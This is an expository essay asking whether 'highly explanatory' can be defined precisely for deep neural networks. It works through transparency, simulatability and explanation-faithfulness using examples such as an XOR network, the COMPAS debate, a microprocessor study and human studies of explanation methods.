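# Can "Highly Explanatory" Be Made Precise for Deep Neural Networks?

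## What "highly explanatory" could mean

An explanatory model helps show why something is so, not just that it is. Scientists and engineers call some models highly explanatory and others not, but the phrase has no standard definition. This matters most for deep neural networks, the computer models behind current language and image systems, because they often perform very well while the people who build them cannot say how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. Most of the literature uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for the same cluster of ideas. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical work, treats the two words together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic difference between them.

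### How a deep neural network works

A deep neural network (from here on, a network) is a function built from many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,  a = f(z)

The result a is the unit's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

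Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit, and it computes "exclusive or" (XOR): the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. All the weights into the hidden units are 1, and the hidden biases are 0 and −1. The output unit has weights 1 and −2 and no bias. Written out:

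h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single unit that outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold can only divide the inputs with a straight line. The network needs a hidden layer because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair of activations, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the activations for the other two inputs.

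The textbook chooses the weights in this example by hand, but in practice they are set by training. Engineers collect a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, pick a measure of error called the loss, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. They usually hold back part of the data as a test set, to check whether the network also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. Large networks have billions of weights, but the arithmetic in each unit is much the same as above.

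The distribution of inputs is which inputs a network receives and how often it receives each one. A description of a network can be right for one distribution and wrong for another. For example, "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is right for the four inputs in the table, but the same network also outputs 1 for (0.5, 0.5), where neither input is 1. Over all numbers, the network computes a tent function of the sum x₁ + x₂. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2, and is 0 everywhere else.

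### Three things that people call explanatory

People use "explanatory model" to mean a network, a description of a network, or a network whose own form is supposed to be the explanation.

Neuroscientists use networks in the first of these ways, as models of something in the world. They compare the layers of an image-recognition network with successive regions of the ventral visual system, a brain pathway involved in recognising objects. The explanandum, or thing to be explained, is then a fact about the brain. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues grant that such networks predict the responses of visual neurons to new images much better than older models do, and ask what else the networks would need to explain anything. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins argue that some of them do explain, against critics who worry that mimicking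 an animal's performance reveals nothing about its brain.

When the network itself is the thing being explained, the model is a description of it. This can be a sentence, a diagram, or a simpler model, such as a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that engineers often call such an approximation an "explanation" of the network, which is confusing because philosophers of science normally use the word for a statement of causes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a given network is well defined.

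Other researchers try to build models whose own structure explains their outputs, without a separate description. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by training them with few connections. The circuits (the units and connections that carry out a particular task) were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss. However, such networks are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable networks.

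A sentence can be true under one of these uses and false under another. For example, "the connections got their strengths from the training algorithm" is true of an image-recognition network but may well be false of the brain that the network is meant to model, and a careful modeller does not assert it of the brain. Colaço and colleagues note that researchers can attribute a network's layered structure to the visual system without also attributing its learning rule.

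A description can also get every output right and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Suppose someone says that the XOR network computes OR (1 if at least one input is 1) and AND (1 if both are), then subtracts AND from OR. On the four inputs this gives 0, 1, 1, 0, as the network does. But for (1, 1) the OR step gives 1 and the hidden unit h₁ gives 2, so the description wrongly implies that no intermediate value in the network exceeds 1. The same description would correctly explain the outputs of a program that an engineer had written to compute OR minus AND. A description that matches a network's outputs has behavioural faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for fit to the network, which here means that the intermediate steps match too.

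The third example is a medical one. In the mid-1990s researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system, which produced readable rules, arrived at the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount where it came from. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. Two decades later they fitted a new model to the records of 14,199 patients from that project. It has the form

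g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed rescaling, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Anyone can look at the asthma term and see that it pulls the prediction down. So "asthma lowers the risk score" is a true and complete account of what that term does, while "asthma lowers the risk" is false of patients who do not get intensive care. The model is highly explanatory of its own outputs, and badly misleading about pneumonia.

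### Why the notion is disputed

People who agree on which of these uses they mean can still disagree, because they also ask for different properties. A model is transparent if a person can inspect and follow the parts and steps that produce its outputs. It is simulatable if a person who has the model, or a description of it, can work out its output for an input in reasonable time. It is predictable if some method forecasts its behaviour correctly, whether or not anyone follows its steps. The XOR network has all three properties, so we can't use it to decide which of them counts.

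Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often called some models interpretable, typically linear ones, and others uninterpretable, typically deep networks, but few defined the word. This complaint started much of the later discussion. Lipton reasoned that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and finding causes in data, and they proposed equally varied properties to provide it. Lipton's classification of these properties, which divides transparency into the levels of the whole model, its components and the training algorithm, is still widely used.

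Six years later, Beisbart and Räz found the concept no more settled. Some of the definitions they collected require that a human can understand the operations of the system. Another requires that people can extract knowledge from the model about relationships in the data, and the asthma case shows that this is a different requirement. One group of philosophers had argued that explaining a network's outputs poses no problem, because a network is a web of causes and so a causal explanation always exists, even if it is hard to grasp. Beisbart and Räz reply that this is a stipulation, and that computer scientists would hardly struggle for explainability if every network already had it. The reply seems right about how people use the word, but it does not show what more they are asking for. Philosophers of science have no agreed account of explanation in general that could fill this gap. Writers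 also use the same terms differently. Lipton uses "transparency" for the workings of a model, whereas Mittelstadt reserves it for how an organisation designed, tested and governs the system.

The dispute remains unresolved in 2026. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability does not exist and never will. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) quotes this remark to introduce a new definition. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing definitions give no way to test whether a model is interpretable or to design one that is. They propose four formal conditions, including that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), published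 a few months later, still lists the formal conditions as an open question.

### What a precise definition would have to do

A definition can be written in symbols and still be imprecise. We can ask five questions of any proposal, and each rules out something that people have suggested or easily might.

A precise definition of "highly explanatory" should let us judge whether, or preferably how well, something explains a stated explanandum. Colaço and colleagues call the general question of whether networks explain the visual system ill-posed, because colour vision and object recognition need different explanations and a network may help with only one of them. Explanations of a network also depend on the question. "Why is the output 0 for (1, 1)?", "why does the network compute XOR?" and "why does it have these weights?" are different questions, and the table above contains answers to only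 the first two. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests stating both what one wants to explain (such as a single output or a network's success on new data) and what one may use to explain it (the weights, the training procedure, the dataset). Stating both is enough to resolve many apparent disagreements.

The definition should also agree with the clear cases. The XOR network, with its weights written out, explains its four outputs about as well as anything could. A bare printout of a language model's several billion weights does not explain why the model produced a certain word. These cases must be particular models, not families of models. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact network.

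A more serious danger is that a definition can be satisfied trivially. Beisbart and Räz report an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that an entirely correct explanation would duplicate the original model. If a definition ranks explanations only by accuracy, then the best explanation of a network is a copy of it. Räz describes two similar failures. One could answer any question about an output by citing the model's whole history, including its training data, and the answer would be true and relevant but far too large to grasp. Or one could let the person asking decide freely what counts as a good answer, in which case any answer could qualify.

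The result also should not depend on arbitrary choices. If we double both weights into h₁ in the XOR network and halve the weight out of it, h₁ becomes twice as large, but its contribution to the output is unchanged, so the network gives the same output for every possible input. A definition that scored networks by the size of their weights would score these two differently for no good reason. Lipton gives an example from statistics. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so an explanation based on that weight partly reflects the analyst's choice of inputs. Dependence on an audience is less worrying, provided that the definition names the audience, because whether a given expert can follow an explanation is a matter of fact, even if a layperson cannot follow it.

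Finally, somebody other than the proposer must be able to check the result. Suppose the definition requires a person's forecast to agree with the model on every input. Barbiero and colleagues consider images of 10 by 10 pixels, with each pixel black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Checking a sample is feasible, but the score is then an estimate that holds for the distribution of inputs the sample came from.

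The word "highly" presupposes that models can be more or less explanatory, which fits what most of these authors say. Colaço and colleagues advise asking how much explanatory information a model conveys, and offer the comparison that a taste for ultra-processed food partly explains a person's weight. A yes-or-no definition would need a cutoff, and its placement would be arbitrary in a way that a good definition avoids. With a scale, two people can disagree about where "highly" begins and still agree about which of two models ranks higher, but they must first fix the explanandum. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is the better account of the XOR network for someone who cares about four inputs, while the tent is better for someone who cares about all of them.

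## Explanatory as transparent

Anyone who has the weights of the XOR network can work through them and see why it outputs 0 for (1, 1), without a separate explanation. This suggests that a model is highly explanatory when it is transparent, and that deep networks fall short because nobody can follow what happens inside them. Transparency in this sense explains the model's own behaviour, and a transparent model can still mislead people about the world, as the asthma case shows.

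### The case for open models

In the best-known defence of this view, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make decisions about matters such as bail to replace black boxes with models that are interpretable by construction. A black box is a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand, as deep networks tend to be, or secret because a company owns it.

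Rudin argues that a simpler model fitted to explain a black box's outputs must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect match could replace the black box. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who relies on it can't be sure which cases those are. A transparent model doesn't have this problem because its own workings are the explanation.

This argument does not show that explanations must be wrong. The tent function gives exactly the same output as the XOR network for every input and is easier to understand than the weights, so a description can be perfectly accurate without being a copy of the network. Rudin could reply that we should then use the tent function instead of the network. That may be good practical advice, but it does not make the tent function an inaccurate description.

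Rudin's argument about how a model produces its outputs is stronger. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary system, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce most of COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS never uses race. The linear model has a fair amount of behavioural faithfulness, but it may have no explanatory faithfulness, and outsiders cannot check because COMPAS's workings are secret. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Heat maps that highlight which parts of an image a recognition network uses have a similar defect.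 In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network chose one label over the other.

Transparency also helps people use a model properly. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if people enter 1% of these wrongly, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error.

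Rudin calls it a myth that open models must be less accurate, at least for data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes. The CORELS algorithm produced a three-rule model that uses only those two features and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. These examples are convincing for tables of data, but they are little evidence about images or language. Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define. Researchers have trained language models with few connections to make them readable, but the training was very inefficient.

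Later work by Rudin and others concerns the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that these sets are large in practice. Two models with nearly identical accuracy can yield contradictory explanations, with the same feature raising the score in one and lowering it in the other. Even a faithful explanation of a trained network therefore describes one arbitrary member of the set. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it matters much less to a defendant whose bail depends on the model the court uses.

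Rudin holds that interpretability cannot have a general definition because the notion depends on the domain. An interpretable model usually has a form constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. For example, its designers may force the predicted risk to rise as a certain quantity rises. This is sensible guidance for designers, but we cannot use it to determine how transparent a given deep network is.

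### What has to be open

Lipton equates transparency at the level of the whole model with simulatability, which means that a person must be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A network with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word. A person who did one per second would need more than 30 years, so large networks fail this test by a wide margin. But some large models need only short calculations. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each case follows a single short path.

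The parts are transparent if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, a property Lipton calls decomposability. The XOR network is decomposable for inputs of 0 and 1 because h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Large networks generally aren't decomposable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the meaningful variables in a network are usually features that researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles, rather than its neurons or weights.

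The training algorithm is transparent if we understand how it behaves. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton observed that deep learning has no such guarantee, and that nobody understood why its training methods work so well. Understanding training would explain something different, namely why the network has the weights it has. A person can follow every step of the XOR network and know nothing about training, since the weights in the textbook example were chosen by hand.

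*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a skilled user knows about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. A user can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages were meant to perform, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Someone who understands all the code on a balloon-borne telescope may still not know that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in its memory.

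Engineers can achieve run transparency for a deep network by recording the hardware, the input and every activation. They also have some structural transparency, at least for smaller networks, because they can trace each neuron's response to a new image through the layers. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency. They know the algorithm that trained the network but not the one it learned, so they cannot say why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

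Creel also denies that following the steps is enough for transparency. Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that this could take longer than a human lifetime, and that a person who finished might still not understand how the steps together produce the result. Lipton's requirement of reasonable time addresses only the first problem, and it doesn't specify how much of the model a person must follow. For example, someone might trace the one path that immediately produces an error message and know nothing about the rest of the program.

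### Complete access without an explanation

Developers have published the weights of many networks, so anyone with suitable hardware can read every weight and activation exactly. Nobody would say that publishing the weights explained these networks. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account, warns that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works.

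Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make the difficulty precise. Let f be a network and x an input for which f(x) = y. The "straightforward explanation" of this output is the computational trace, the complete record of every calculation the network makes on x. For the XOR network and the input (1, 1), the trace is:

h₁ = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2
h₂ = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
y = ReLU(2 − 2 × 1) = 0

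Such a trace exists for every network and every input, and it is a formal proof that f(x) = y.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be about the network itself rather than the wider system, refer to real entities inside the network, give an unbroken chain of causes, and make testable predictions. The trace meets all four and is perfectly accurate, but they score it against a list of explanatory virtues and judge it a poor explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing. It fails on simplicity, which they count among the three most important virtues, and it also treats each input separately and reveals no general principle.

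The three lines above seem like a good explanation, though, so traces are not always poor explanations. This trace is short because the network is small, and it explains the output for only one input. It does not explain what the network does in general. For example, finding the output for (1, 0.9) would require another trace, whereas the tent function immediately gives 0.1. For a large language model, the trace behind a single word contains billions of numbers, so it is a poor explanation of even one output.

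Computer chips are a useful test because we know what a good explanation of a chip looks like. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, so Jonas and Kording could exactly simulate it starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every wire and transistor. Jonas and Kording analysed these data with standard neuroscience methods.

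Jonas and Kording first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so a researcher who inferred a transistor's function from the game it stopped would be wrong. They also found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of these was directly related to that brightness. A statistical method for inferring which parts of the chip influence which others found some real connections and missed others. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals, picked out the chip's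 clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but identifying them explains little about how the chip processes information.

Engineers explain the same chip as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small storage locations inside the chip). The arithmetic unit does the addition using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't mention individual transistors, and none of the neuroscience methods produced it.

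The study covered only the start-up of three games, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the experiments that disabled parts of the chip would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation. Access did help, because they needed the reconstruction to simulate the chip. But even with complete access, standard methods failed to recover an explanation that most computer science undergraduates learn. Trained networks may be even harder to explain, because nobody designed their internal organisation and they may have no comparable hierarchy.

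The same question has come up in law. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that her credit was not good enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to provide. An expert had advised the Vienna court that the minimum included the mathematical formula behind the score. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, according to its press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It also rejected a detailed description of every step, which is more or less a computational trace. The company must instead describe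 the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

This ruling interprets a statute and is not a general theory of explanation. The Court reasoned from the customer's need to understand and challenge the decision, whereas an auditor checking the arithmetic would need the formula. But the Court distinguished disclosure from explanation without taking a side in the philosophical debate.

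### Transparency as comprehensible structure

Defenders of transparency can reply that it means being able to comprehend a model's structure, not just having access to it. Rudin counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated to comprehend, even if it is public. Creel's functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, not possession of the code.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) develops this reading by defining interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability is the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science, so it requires at least some interpretability. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, cosmologists describe the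 density of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies sit, with formulas whose parameters they understand, but they cannot explain why the formulas have the shape they do.

Gambhir and colleagues place Newton's law of gravity near the top of their scale of interpretability, because a physicist can tell from its form alone that closed orbits are possible, whatever the strength of gravity. They call deep networks "barely interpretable" even when anyone can inspect the code, and compare them to a pseudorandom number generator, whose output a person could work out in principle but not in practice. Models that users cannot access rank lowest, however simple they are. Access is therefore necessary for interpretability but far from sufficient, which is consistent with the published networks, the traces and the chip.

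However, "comprehensible" now needs a measure. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down. They also say that an interpretable model is by definition one that a human can easily approximate, and that the user decides what counts as interpretable. Their own comparison shows that these criteria can conflict. A pseudorandom number generator can have a very short description, yet nobody can approximate its output without running it. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* distinguishes a related pair of meanings: "transparency" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to know about it. Comprehensibility depends on who is trying to understand the structure, whereas access can be specified without mentioning anyone's abilities.

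So the reply does turn transparency into another criterion, or a mixture of several. Transparency itself contributes a way to check that an explanation describes what the model really computes. ProPublica's linear model was short, easy to follow and fairly accurate, but it may still have been wrong about whether COMPAS uses race. Access to COMPAS would help settle that. However, we cannot use access to rank two models that are both fully open, such as the XOR network and a language model with published weights. To rank them, we have to say what a person should be able to do with each.

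## Explanatory as simulatable by a person

On the simulatability view, a model is highly explanatory if a person who has the model, or a description of it, can work out its output for a new input in reasonable time. By this definition, the XOR network is more explanatory than a language model with published weights, although both are fully open.

### What a simulation test has to fix

A definition along these lines has to say who does the simulating, what they receive, how long they have and which inputs count. With these fixed, simulatability is a probability:

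S = Pr[h(e, x) = f(x)], with x drawn from D

Here f is the model, e is the material the person receives, D is the distribution of inputs, and h(e, x) is the answer that someone from a stated group reaches within the time limit.

Researchers choose e differently. Lipton gives the person the input and all the model's parameters, and requires them to step through every calculation. This tests whether the model itself is simple, and a person would fail it on any large network. Most later experiments instead supply some explanation and check only whether the person gets the model's output right. This tests a description of the model, so a person might pass even when the network is large.

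The time limit can be useful without being exact. Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude. People can disagree about whether a minute or a week is reasonable, a factor of about 10,000, and still agree that 30 years is not.

A description's score depends heavily on which inputs are tested. The rule "1 when exactly one input is 1" scores 100% on the XOR network's four original inputs, but not when the inputs can be any numbers. A list of the network's outputs also scores 100% on the inputs it covers, so a sensible test uses inputs that the description does not mention.

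A reader may also score well without help from the description. If a network always outputs "no", anyone who has seen a few examples can predict its output. Many experimenters therefore measure accuracy with and without the description and report the difference. This difference measures how much the description helps the reader, not a property of the model. A correct description of a very simple network may not improve accuracy, because the reader could already predict every output.

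### Programs that outplay people

Barnett, in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that Lipton's definition excludes every program that is better than people at its task. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, plays games by trying out many continuations from the current position, tracking which moves tend to lead to wins, and picking a move on that basis. A person who could go through this procedure in reasonable time would play as well as the program. Nobody can do this with a strong program, so it is not simulatable. But programmers know exactly how it chooses a move, so it seems wrong to call it uninterpretable.

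Barnett's solution is to separate two kinds of simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours and then run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes, without consulting the model or a printout of its weights. Tree search has theory simulatability because its rules are short, even if choosing one move on paper would take years. A large network lacks it because nobody can memorise its weights in a few hours, or at present replace them with a procedure that a person could learn.

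This answers the objection, but allowing unlimited paper and time makes the criterion too permissive. A simple pseudorandom number generator meets it, because a programmer can learn its rule in an hour. Some game-playing networks are a worse problem, because they train only on games against themselves, so the rules of the game, the training procedure and the initial random numbers determine the weights. Someone who had memorised these could in principle repeat the training on paper, recover the weights and run the network without learning how it chooses moves.

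Barnett would presumably reject this case, since the model is taken away so that the person has to figure out how it makes decisions. But then the definition depends on what counts as figuring something out, which it doesn't explain. A time limit on the paper calculation would exclude this case too, but a limit of a month would also exclude a strong tree search. Theory simulatability is best understood as a test of whether a procedure is short enough to learn, which is different from whether it is easy to carry out.

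### Training networks to resemble small trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, tried to make networks simulatable by changing how they are trained. Their method, tree regularisation, favours networks that a small decision tree can imitate. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, so a person can follow it by hand. Training minimises

error on the training data + λ Ω(W)

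where W is the network's weights, Ω(W) is a penalty for being hard to simulate, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Wu and colleagues compute the penalty as follows:

1. Run the network on a reference set of inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions (not to the correct answers), and prune it.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average. This average path length is Ω(W).

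Standard training requires a calculation of how a small change in each weight would change the total, and fitting a tree does not provide this. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate Ω(W) from the weights, using sets of weights whose path lengths they have already computed. They use the estimate as the penalty and retrain the smaller network from time to time as the main network changes.

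They tested the method on medical records and speech. One dataset covered 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the trees asked 2 to 10 questions on average, the new networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with standard penalties on large weights. The new networks also usually did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

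The trees were useful to a sepsis specialist, who thought it made sense that the tree for mechanical ventilation relied on measures of breathing. The specialist also noticed that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk, and some with organ failure a low one. These predictions led to hypotheses about what the data had left out.

However, the tree and the network did not always agree. They matched on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where a doctor who followed the tree perfectly would get a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. Barnett concludes that these networks are, strictly speaking, not simulatable. Rudin makes the same complaint about approximate explanations, although here the training at least pushes the network towards the tree. *Optimizing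 for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later used separate trees for different regions of the input where a single tree fitted badly.

Barnett's other complaint, that the method nearly doubles training time, is less serious. A pass through the speech data took 2,116 seconds with a standard penalty and 3,977 when it included retraining the second network, but Wu and colleagues retrained that network only once every 25 passes, so the average was 2,191 seconds. A bigger obstacle to using the method on modern networks is that it needs inputs a person can ask questions about, such as respiration rate. A tree of questions like "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.3?" would not help anyone. Path length is also only a proxy for human effort.

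### Do explanations help people predict?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured the effect on people directly. Some earlier experiments had tested people on the same examples that the explanations covered, so an explanation could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of network, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

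In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by always giving the correct label.

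The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output. The prototype method points to a similar known example, the decision boundary method shows edits that would flip the output, and the composite method combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by test.

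| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. Only two of the twenty changes in accuracy, LIME on census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty, so this is weak evidence that even these methods help. The confidence intervals were wide, typically about ten points either way, so the experiment could have missed real benefits.

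In one failure, Anchor explained a review's positive label by the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and the student could not use it to predict the new output.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a student would get the next answer right. If that holds generally, we cannot find out whether a model is simulatable by asking people whether they feel they understand it.

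### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers in plain words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations have counterfactual simulatability, meaning that they let a reader infer the model's answers to related questions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also call pork belly hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

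For each explanation, Chen and colleagues generated related questions and discarded those from which a reader could infer no answer. They then computed two scores:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Precision alone is not enough, because an explanation that lets people predict the model's answers only to near-copies of the original question could score 100%. On yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, which agrees with the result on students' ratings.

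These scores lack a baseline, since a reader might have predicted many of the answers from the original answer alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied one with their normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the NSG is 1/3. The measure is undefined when A₀ is 100%, as with the network that always outputs "no".

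Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about people described by a few features, such as a patient who may have heart disease. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points (an NSG between 11% and 37%).

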